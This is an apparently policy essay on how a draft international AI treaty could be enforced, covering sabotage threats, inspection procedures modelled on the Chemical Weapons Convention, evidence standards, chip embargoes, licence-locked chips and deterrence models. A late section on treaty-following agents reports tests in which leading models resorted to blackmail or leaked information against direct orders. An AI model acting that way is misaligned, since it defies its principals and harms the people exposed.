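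Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry mainly about poor visibility. (Scher later helped write the MIRI draft treaty.) They think mutual sabotage is stable only if governments can see into each other's projects and interfere with them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to get in. It is unclear how a company could aim for that level, or how long it would last as defences improved. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high while leading models need many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

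*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI-assisted inspections, which could confirm that a project is harmless without exposing its secrets. These would help, but they would need the inspected country's cooperation, so MAIM would begin to depend on an agreement.

The remaining criticism is that sabotage could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring and security may make covert sabotage infeasible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high, but the risk of losing control of AI as lower than in an unrestrained race.

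Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the danger of escalation, so they want governments to tell each other in advance which steps might follow which, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help to limit a conflict if both governments wanted to limit it, but a government could still treat an attack on its most important AI project as the start of a war, particularly if it could not tell whether its military computers were the next target.

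### Should a treaty include it?

A treaty could fix some of these weaknesses. It could replace a vague fear of superintelligence with a limit on training compute, let inspectors look inside data centres, and state how parties might respond to a violation. The MIRI draft does much of this. Barnett and Scher hope that countries threatening each other with sabotage might move to a verified agreement, and ask what could make that possible, giving as examples credible promises not to attack and a share in AI's benefits.

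India and Pakistan made such a promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, including after serious military crises. An AI treaty could protect every declared data centre that inspectors had found to be within the limits, and allow attacks only on hidden or forbidden projects. Without such a promise, governments would have good reason to fear that their declarations and inspections were giving a rival a list of targets, as many Iranian lawmakers believe happened to Iran.

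The threat in Article XII would lose much of its force if parties moved their data centres underground, so to keep an attack feasible, the treaty would have to limit how well they could protect them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited missile defences, which left both superpowers open to retaliation. But AI data centres also need protection from thieves, terrorists and countries outside the treaty. The treaty would have to permit strong locks while banning deep bunkers, and each party would have to leave some of its most valuable computers within reach of a rival's bombs.

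## Who decides that a violation has occurred, and can they decide in time?

Somebody has to decide that the building in western China is a violation before the United States can treat it as one. A government that judges its own accusation can decide within hours, but it may be mistaken or dishonest. A council in which the accused holds a veto will rarely act against that member, whether the accusation is true or false.

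| Who decides | Example | Risk of acting on a false accusation | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accusing state | Article XII of the MIRI draft | High, because the accuser judges its own evidence | Low, though it may be afraid to act |
| A technical body | Chemical weapons investigators in Syria | Low if it has access to the site | Moderate, because states can refuse access or oppose its mandate |
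| A political council | Inspections under the MIRI draft | Low for members with a veto, higher for unpopular outsiders | High if the accused has a veto |
| A council that must vote to stop a response | Chemical weapons inspections; the snapback on Iran | Fairly high, because a weak accusation goes ahead unless enough members object | Low, because a split council cannot stop the response |

Even a technical body, which seems the obvious compromise, depends on governments. In 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the team blamed both government forces and Islamic State. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that a similar team for Ukraine might need the support of a majority of member states. Careful investigation is also slow. In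 March 2026 Britain's representative, Rampling, welcomed the team's latest report in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The report attributed a 2016 attack to the Syrian government, which had fallen in December 2024.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles an accusation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, assigns decisions about violations to different actors at different stages. Its text, published by the OPCW, gives a party that suspects a violation two ways to proceed.

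The milder option is to ask for an explanation. The party can send its question through the Executive Council, which has 41 members elected by all the parties. The accused state has ten days to answer. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for further explanation, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence. After sixty days without a resolution, the accuser can request a special session of all the parties.

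The stronger option is a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any place on another party's territory. The accuser doesn't have to request an explanation first. The inspection works as follows:

1. The accuser sends a request to the Council and the OPCW's director-general, describing the suspected violation and the information behind it.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
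3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
4. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary runs, they have up to 72 hours more to negotiate.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the accused agrees to extend it. The accused may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.
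6. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and also considers whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay part of the cost.

An accused state could therefore keep inspectors outside a disputed boundary for about five days after it learned where they were going. But it could not veto the inspection, and a divided Council could not block it either.

Punishing a violation requires much more agreement. The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance, so 14 members can block a decision by withholding their votes. The parties together may then suspend the violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures. It makes sense to require less agreement for inspections than for penalties, because a mistaken inspection inconveniences the accused for only a few days.

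No party had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had preferred less formal missions, including ones to Syria, Britain and Ukraine. The same update warned that missing paperwork could seriously delay an inspection. Fifty-one parties had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and twenty had not given adequate information about visas. Waiting for a visa could make inspectors miss deadlines that are counted in hours.

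Nobody has used the right to request an inspection, for several plausible reasons. The accuser has to disclose some of its intelligence, and an inspection that finds nothing may make the accused look innocent. The accused may also respond with a request of its own. Some officials and analysts have worried that the right will stop deterring anyone if states never use it. The threat of an inspection might have discouraged some violations, but nobody can measure how many.

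### A reply within the deadline

A dispute in 2026 shows how little a deadline for answering can achieve. In February, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed in prison two years earlier with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. Russia dismissed this as "absurd insinuations" and argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover the toxin, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*. Rampling said that the OPCW's director-general had confirmed that the Convention did cover it.

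The five governments sent Russia formal questions through the Council on 5 March. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day deadline, and France followed up on 4 May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. On 3 July the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russians involved in developing chemical weapons, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning* (2026).

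Russia met its deadline, but the accusers still relied on their own judgment and their own sanctions. Governments had already put questions to Russia through the same procedure in 2021, after an earlier poisoning of Navalny (The Moscow Times, 2021). The Convention can require a government to answer by a certain date, but it cannot ensure that the answer is true or satisfies anyone.

### The MIRI draft has shorter deadlines and a veto

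Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortened the deadlines. Under Article XI of their draft, an accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, though Scher and colleagues say even five days may be too long. Under Article X, once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the accused party must grant access within 24 hours.

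The draft also changes the voting rule, which matters more. A challenge inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, whether of the building in western China or of a site in Texas. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so either government could also delay an inspection by repeatedly asking for more information. A smaller country with no seat on the Council could not block or delay an inspection in these ways.

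The veto matters less at declared data centres, where inspectors would be present continuously. The draft also gives both governments everything the agreement's technical body learns and lets them use satellites and spies. But a hidden building is the kind of place that needs a challenge inspection.

After an inspection, the Council must agree before it can declare a violation, require a party to give up chips or recommend an attack, so China could block any of these steps as well. Article XII of the draft, however, lets one government decide alone to bomb a building that inspectors could enter only if two governments agreed.

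This gives the accused a reason to accept an inspection, because refusing might lead to something worse. It also gives an impatient accuser an excuse to skip the inspection, on the grounds that the Council would never have approved it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, the United States could get inspectors into the building first.

That rule would not work for a council of two, because if the accuser and the accused could not vote, nobody would be left to stop a frivolous request. The two governments could add neutral members to the Council, or allow every inspection and rely on the draft's limit of twenty challenge inspections a year per country. The book's version of the treaty has a larger council that decides by majority, which would also stop either government from blocking an inspection alone.

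Both treaties also have rules about what leaves the site while inspectors wait. The Convention lets inspectors check most vehicles, but not people or their private cars. This is reasonable for tonnes of chemicals, but an engineer could carry a trained model out on a portable drive. The MIRI draft lets officials inspect people as well as vehicles. Neither rule would stop an engineer from sending a copy over a network before the inspectors arrived.

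### Iraq in 2003

An accuser can be badly wrong even when it has large intelligence agencies and there are inspectors in the accused country, as the United States was before it led the invasion of Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors returned.

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his government's evidence to the Council. He said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges and was moving banned material before inspectors arrived. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs.

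The inspectors had begun to check these claims. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council nine days later that the truck movements in one set of photographs could have been routine. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

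Inspectors also found a real violation. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had started to destroy its stock under supervision. Blix said the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

The invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The claim about mobile laboratories had come mainly from an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not itself questioned before the war. He later admitted that he had lied. In 2005 an American presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

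American officials had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had deceived and obstructed inspectors in the past. Many governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons. But the inspectors were steadily weakening the American case, and the United States was not obliged to wait for them or to reconsider.

Article XII of the MIRI draft also does not say what happens if inspectors contradict the accuser. A treaty could forbid an attack while inspectors have full access to the site and the machines there are switched off. An AI treaty would need the shutdown because it could not let a training run continue for the months that Blix wanted for inspections.

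### What does "credible evidence" mean?

In ordinary legal usage, evidence is credible if a reasonable person could believe it. This is a low standard, because evidence can be credible even when the other side has better evidence. New York once kept people on a register of suspected child abusers if there was "some credible evidence" against them. In *Valmonte v. Bane* (1994), a federal appeals court noted that nearly three-quarters of those who applied for removal succeeded, and it found the procedure unconstitutional.

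International courts require stronger evidence when the accusation is grave. In 2007 the International Court of Justice said that charges of exceptional gravity, in that case genocide, require evidence that is "fully conclusive". In its 2003 judgment on American attacks against Iranian oil platforms, the court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". That was not enough to justify the attacks as self-defence. The OPCW's Syria team uses an intermediate standard, reasonable grounds to believe that someone was responsible.

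Suppose that 200 buildings in China draw as much power as the suspected site and have taken similar deliveries, and that two of them are secretly being used for forbidden training runs. American analysts look for a set of warning signs that appears at 90 per cent of sites with forbidden runs and 5 per cent of sites without them. They would flag about two buildings with forbidden runs and ten without. The evidence against each flagged building would be credible, but the chance that it contained a forbidden run would be only about 15 per cent.

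A second warning sign, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise that chance to about 77 per cent, and a third to about 98 per cent. But independence is hard to establish. High power use and a large cooling system are not independent signs, because one explains the other, and reports from two intelligence agencies may come from the same informant.

People who take the danger most seriously might accept a low standard anyway. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But a 15 per cent chance of a violation implies a smaller chance of catastrophe, because a violation leads to catastrophe only if the run produces a dangerous system and nobody contains it. An attack also helps only if it stops the run. The chance that the attack prevents a catastrophe is therefore smaller than 15 per cent, perhaps much smaller, and the accuser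 has to weigh it against the chance of starting a war.

The appropriate standard of evidence also depends on the response. A fifteen per cent chance that a violation has occurred is enough to justify an inspection but far too little to justify an air strike. The MIRI draft hardly distinguishes between the two, since it requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack. A clearer treaty would set a higher standard for each harsher response.

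Such a clause would also have to specify what the accuser must prove. The MIRI draft's presumption about the aim of unauthorised training spares the United States from proving intent, but it would still have to show how much training took place, and satellites cannot count computing operations. Power use and chip deliveries give at best an upper limit on how much training a site can do.

### Is the complaint procedure fast enough?

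Suppose each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed in the 16-bit number format that the MIRI draft uses to define the chip's capacity. Training time is the total FLOP divided by the combined speed of the chips, so a thousand chips would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^24 FLOP. A developer using a faster 8-bit format might reach 10^15 operations a second per chip, and a thousand chips could then pass the limit in under two weeks.

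| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Could outsiders find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years | Probably |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | Yes, it would be hard to hide |

The last column follows the estimates of Scher and colleagues.

A complaint that went through the whole procedure in the MIRI draft would take at least six days, five for clarification and one for access, even if the Council approved the inspection immediately. A party could skip clarification and request an inspection at once, but it would still need the Council's consent.

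Six days is fast enough for a training run on 1,000 chips. If the United States complained on the first day, inspectors could reach the building with more than three weeks of training left. A run on 10,000 chips would pass the limit before China had to provide any clarification, and one on 100,000 would pass it before China had to acknowledge the complaint. The procedure therefore works best against small clusters, which outsiders are least likely to find.

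This problem is less serious if the complaint comes before training starts. Under Article V of the draft, any undeclared cluster larger than sixteen H100s is a violation, whatever its owner does with it. The United States could complain as soon as the racks arrived, or raise its concerns while the building was going up. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day deadline would then be quick enough and leave time for several rounds of questions.

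If a declared data centre switched overnight from permitted work to a forbidden run, no complaint procedure would be fast enough. The treaty would then depend on inspectors and equipment already on site. The draft envisages chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance, but that decision would again require China's consent. Chips that shut down automatically and restarted only after inspectors were satisfied would avoid the veto.

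### Passing the limit does not make a system dangerous

A 10^24 FLOP run would not by itself produce a superintelligence, so the seven-hour figure is less alarming than it sounds. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more training compute by mid-2025. They chose 10^24 FLOP as the limit because they expect systems below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves a margin for better algorithms. A violator could therefore break the limit without gaining anything dangerous.

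Breakout time, the time a violator needs to obtain what the treaty forbids, is therefore longer than the time needed to pass the limit, but nobody knows how much longer. If a dangerous system needed 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, 100,000 chips would take about 290 days, which would give the United States time to inspect, negotiate and impose sanctions. A smaller cluster would take so many years that its chips would probably wear out first.

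These figures could be too reassuring. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, 10,000 chips could finish the run in 290 days, and another tenfold improvement would let 1,000 chips do the same. A violator might also start from an existing model instead of training a new one. With 1,000 chips, it would reach the draft's lower limit for such further training in about three days.

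Negotiators could narrow Article XII's undefined exception for emergencies by defining an emergency as a situation in which a dangerous system might soon exist, rather than one in which a training run would soon pass 10^24 FLOP. Most early violations would then leave weeks or months for milder responses. The treaty could also require the accuser to publish an estimate of the violator's breakout time and to wait for inspectors if that estimate is longer than the inspection would take.

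The accuser would have a reason to make its estimate short, and other governments would struggle to check it. An interim shutdown would reduce the pressure to guess. China would have to switch off the suspected machines as soon as it received a complaint, and the United States could check by satellite whether the building was giving off less heat. If the accusation proved false, China would have lost several days of computing. That might tempt the United States to make false accusations, so the treaty would need to limit how often a party could demand a shutdown and require it to pay for any based on a false accusation.

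## What penalties short of attack could an AI treaty authorise?

Under an AI treaty, a violator could lose its supply of chips, its access to shared AI systems, or money it deposited when it joined. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) is named after this kind of enforcement, which excludes a rule-breaker from the benefits of cooperation without using violence. The medieval Church enforced its law this way by excommunicating people.

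Outcasting works best when it doesn't require the violator's cooperation. The Netherlands can refuse to sell China a chipmaking machine without China's consent, but an order to switch off a data centre achieves nothing if China ignores it. Hathaway and Shapiro similarly note that a port can forbid an unsafe oil tanker to sail, but somebody has to seize the ship if the crew sails anyway.

The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

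| Penalty | Who must cooperate | Time to take effect | Against the US | Against China | Against a smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip embargo | Countries in the chip supply chain | Months to years | Weak | Moderate but declining | Strong |
| Loss of shared AI systems | Whoever runs the systems | Minutes to days | Weak | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Revoked computing licence | Governments where the computers are | Days | Weak | Weak | Strong if it rents computers abroad |
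| Chips that need renewed permission | Whoever issues the permission | Days to weeks | Strong if installed | Strong if installed | Strong if installed |
| Capped trade retaliation | A panel and the injured state | Years | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Days after a ruling | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate | Moderate |

### Cutting off the supply of chips

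Under a chip embargo, the parties would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to a violator. Only a few governments would have to take part. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the International Business Times. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the key machines for making chips come from the Netherlands.

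These suppliers would lose a lot of money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. A treaty could make the embargo compulsory so that no supplier profited by staying out. The UN arms embargo on South Africa was voluntary from 1963 until it became binding in 1977. Hathaway and Shapiro think compulsory sanctions generally work better, but governments find them harder to agree on.

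China has already replaced many of its imported chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 55 per cent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*) to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, when Huawei had 28 per cent (figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, 2026).

Other estimates put China closer to self-sufficiency. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would make nearly 90 per cent of the high-end AI chips sold in China in 2026. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero. The estimates may differ partly because they count different chips. TrendForce looked only at high-end chips, and IDC did not say whether its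 figures included smuggled ones.

Market share also overstates China's independence, because its chips are slower. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first six months, well below that pace. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

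The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC and thinks it is on track to make enough of the main processor component to meet large domestic demand. But a finished AI chip also needs fast memory, so an embargo that included South Korea would still hurt China's AI chip production.

China's loss would also depend on how much it was buying. In January 2026, under a new rule, the United States began to consider licences for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. Losing that supply would be a severe penalty. But China has made its companies seek approval before they import even the Nvidia chips that the United States allows, so it may never come to depend on them.

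American policy is part of the reason. The United States banned sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, then suddenly allowed them again. Howard Yu, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, says in Ngày Nay's *Đằng sau lệnh cấm chip Nvidia của Trung Quốc* that Beijing seems to have decided that relying on American technology is riskier than developing its own. Repeated threats to cut off chips therefore weaken later ones. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has already adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.

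An embargo would also not affect chips a violator already has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. In the test case, the machines in the building in western China would keep running and probably finish the job. If they broke down, China could replace them with a few days of Huawei's production. An embargo would matter more for a project that needed hundreds of thousands of chips over several years, and such projects may well be more dangerous.

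Most countries make no advanced chips, so an embargo would hurt them much more than it would hurt countries that do. They could still rent computers abroad under a false name or smuggle in chips, as traders have done with Nvidia chips that the US bars from China.

### Withdrawing shared benefits and licences

The parties could also build or approve AI systems together and let every member use them, for instance for medical research or running public services. If members reached these systems over the internet, the operator could cut off a violator within minutes, but it could not take back a model that the violator had already downloaded.

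Cutting off access to shared AI systems would be most effective against countries that could not build their own, but those countries may not trust the offer to share. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that countries behind in AI might fear that a leading state would break its promise to share as its lead grew. A leader that no longer needed the others could invent a violation as an excuse to cut them off. The treaty could reduce this risk by having several countries run copies of the shared systems, so that no single government could cut off a member.

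If a violator lost its own computers, a licensing system could stop it from renting others. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chips and rules requiring sellers to check who their customers are. They compare licensing to payroll tax, which employers deduct before paying workers so that the government doesn't have to collect it from them later. If a treaty body revoked a company's licence, data centres in other member countries could close the company's accounts the same day.

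Revoking a licence would do little about a data centre that the violating government controlled. If China broke the treaty, for example, it would have to enforce the revocation against itself. Revocation is therefore mainly useful against companies, and against small countries that depend on foreign data centres.

### Chips that stop without permission

Under a scheme that Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, each chip would enforce its own licence by counting its operations and stopping when it had used up an allowance. To continue, the chip would need a new coded message from the licensing authority, and it would check that message against a key stored in a protected circuit. An engineer could carry the message in on a memory stick, so the data centre wouldn't need an internet connection.

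Suppose each licence covered a week's work. At the speeds used earlier, a thousand H100 chips need 29 days to reach the MIRI draft's training limit, so refusing to renew their licences would stop them at least three weeks before they reached it. Ten thousand chips would pass the limit in about three days, before their licences ran out. But if a dangerous system needed a thousand times as much computation as the limit, even 100,000 chips would do only about 2 per cent of it in a week.

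Such chips are still not ready for use, and no large chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that needs a foreign government's regular permission to keep working. In late 2025 Nvidia described optional software that estimates a chip's location, which could help catch smugglers but would not disable the chip. Engineers might be able to add a weaker version of the permission requirement to some existing chips through a software update, but a determined owner could probably remove it.

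Governments would have good reason to fear the lock even if it worked perfectly. Banks, hospitals and armies may come to depend on AI chips, and whoever controlled the licences could shut these services down in a crisis. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

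The United States and China would also have to agree on who issued the licences. Requiring both signatures would let either government shut down the other's AI industry, while requiring only one would let a violator license itself. They could instead give keys to, say, nine neutral countries and require five signatures. The treaty could also limit the lock to chips in large training clusters and exclude those that hospitals and armies use to run finished models.

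Even then, China could cheat by making chips without a lock. Inspectors would need access to Huawei's suppliers and would have to test chips from the production line. American factories would need the same checks. Chips already installed would remain a problem for years.

### Trade retaliation under the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) need permission before they retaliate. A panel first decides whether a government has broken the rules. If that government still doesn't comply, the member that complained may ask to retaliate, and an arbitrator limits how much it can retaliate each year.

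Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 100,000 people, used this system against the United States. In March 2003 it complained that American restrictions on online gambling broke a promise to open the market to foreign services. It won, and in March 2007 another panel found that the United States had not complied with the ruling, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

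Antigua asked for the right to impose retaliation worth $3.4 billion a year. The American government told the arbitrator that this was nearly four times Antigua's economic output and that the true loss was at most $0.5 million (USTR, 2007). In December 2007 the arbitrator allowed $21 million a year.

Restricting American services would mostly have hurt Antigua itself. The arbitrator therefore let Antigua stop protecting American copyrights and other intellectual property up to the same value (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). The American trade analyst Wohl thought this kind of retaliation might give small countries more leverage but could be difficult and costly to manage.

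Antigua still hadn't used the right in 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2014). In 2017 it said that the United States owed it about $200 million and had offered about $2 million, but it was still only threatening to retaliate (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). Hathaway and Shapiro suggest that it had too much to lose. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007, and Antigua also relied on it for security.

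An AI treaty could use the WTO's limits on retaliation for minor violations such as a late declaration, where the main danger is an excessive response. The limits would work poorly for a hidden training run, because an arbitrator could not easily put a yearly price on a small chance of catastrophe, and a rich government might treat the penalty as a fee for breaking the rules. WTO retaliation also doesn't cover past losses, so a government can profit from a violation until the deadline for compliance passes.

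The WTO system has since broken down at the appeal stage. The United States blocked the appointment of new members to the Appellate Body, complaining that it had exceeded its powers. By December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to this empty body, so the ruling doesn't become binding and the winner can't get permission to retaliate.

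The United States did this in early 2023, after China and other complainants won panel rulings against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The European Union, China and others have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them.

An AI treaty could make a panel's ruling binding unless appeal judges reversed it by a fixed date. It could also let judges stay in office until they were replaced. A single government could then no longer stop every penalty by refusing to fill vacancies.

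### Trade limits under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 4 bans trade in those chemicals between parties and countries outside the treaty, and the ban later extended to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty can avoid the restrictions by showing that it follows the same limits. A party that breaks the rules can also lose its trading rights, and all the other parties must then stop trading the chemicals with it.

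Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the trade rules probably helped. South Korea exported many electronic goods and refrigerators, and scholars often cite the threat to these exports as a reason it joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the limits anyway, largely to protect its exports.

But money also mattered. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Companies were also finding affordable substitutes for the chemicals. The evidence therefore supports trade limits combined with financial help more strongly than trade limits alone.

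Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline for ending production, so the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Production ended in 2000.

An AI treaty that allowed chip sales only between its members would give a small country that wanted data centres a strong reason to join. This would be harder if the United States stayed out, because members would have to give up Nvidia's chips.

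Some of these restrictions could work without a ruling on each case. Under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, customs officers stop animals and plants that lack the right permit. Hathaway and Shapiro think such clear rules make an unjustified penalty unlikely. Customs officers could also stop any AI chip missing from the global registry, although they could not tell how a chip would be used after it reached a data centre.

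### Deposits that a violator would lose

Each party could deposit money with a neutral institution when it joined the treaty and lose some of it if a panel found a violation. Economists have proposed similar deposits for climate agreements. The penalty would be quick after a ruling because the institution would already hold the money.

After the hostage crisis of 1979–81, the United States and Iran set up a related arrangement. They put $1 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims that succeeded before a tribunal. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account made awards easy to collect, but from late 1992 Iran failed to keep the balance above the minimum. A treaty that relied on a party to refill an account could have the same problem.

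A deposit would have to be enormous to deter a superpower. According to Epoch AI, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, so losing a $10 billion deposit might hardly matter. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. A large deposit could also keep poor countries out of the treaty, unless each country's deposit were scaled to the size of its economy.

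The parties could instead put up chips as a deposit, by placing data centres in third countries, as MIRI has suggested. Losing the chips would slow the violator's work as well as cost it money. The owner would have to trust the host country not to seize the chips or spy on them. A violator could also move its most important work home before cheating.

In either case, the treaty should let a violator recover part of its deposit by returning to compliance. Otherwise, the deposit would give the violator no reason to stop once it had lost the full amount.

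### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to prevent some violations. States would use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built to refuse any action that would break a chosen treaty. If an official asked such an agent to schedule an undeclared training run or falsify a report to inspectors, it would refuse, but it would still follow lawful orders.

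The article argues that AI agents could otherwise make cheating easier. A human official might refuse an illegal order, leak it to a newspaper or worry about foreign sanctions, but an agent built only to obey would do none of these. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. An agent might also break a treaty without being told to, and other governments would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered it.

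Treaty-following agents could also make promises to share AI benefits more reliable, if the agents controlling the shared systems refused to cut off a member without a ruling. But current AI systems don't reliably follow rules. The article cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked information despite direct orders not to, and it makes its proposal conditional on solving such problems.

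Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent, because a government could give the forbidden work to people or to a different AI system. To stop this, inspectors would have to know which software was running in every important data centre, which is about as hard as checking whether a training run is legal. The article also doesn't cover agents that private companies use, although companies carry out most large training runs. Treaty-following agents would therefore be more useful against accidents and disobedient officials than against a determined government.

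### Penalties for the United States and China

The United States would be the hardest country to exclude. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory stop supplying the country with new chips and chipmaking machines, and American factories could not replace TSMC quickly. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that a state that contributes a lot to a group is hard to punish, because the other members lose what it contributed.

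China could put more pressure on the United States than these allies are likely to. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States lowered some tariffs. An AI treaty could authorise China to restrict these exports if the United States broke the treaty's limits, and authorise the United States to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment if China broke them.

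These threats would become less effective as each country found other suppliers, and either could lead to a wider trade war. Chip locks and large deposits would stay effective longer because they would not depend on the violator's need for imports. But the United States and China would have to accept them before either country had broken the treaty, and let inspectors check that the locks still worked.

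## When does a right to act deter violations, and when does it make conflict likelier?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were arguing about how to catch secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after they caught one. A government will still cheat, he wrote, if "it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, points out that Iklé meant the question as a practical one and tried to answer it, although people often treat it as rhetorical, as though nobody could do anything about a cheat.

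Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought sanctions would deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones. His earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), also separated military measures that restore the position before the treaty from those that go further. Restoring the old position deters very little, because it offers the cheat a bet that Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If China carries out a hidden training run and the United States merely matches it, China is no worse off than if it had never signed, and it might have got away with it.

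### A simple model of deterrence

A small calculation makes Iklé's point more precise. Suppose the Chinese government is deciding whether to start the hidden run. Let p be the chance that others detect it in time, and q the chance that they then stop it. China gains G if the run succeeds and loses L if others stop it, where L includes wasted money, destroyed chips and any sanctions.

Others stop the project only if they both detect it and act, which has a chance of pq. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

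(1 − pq)G < pqL.

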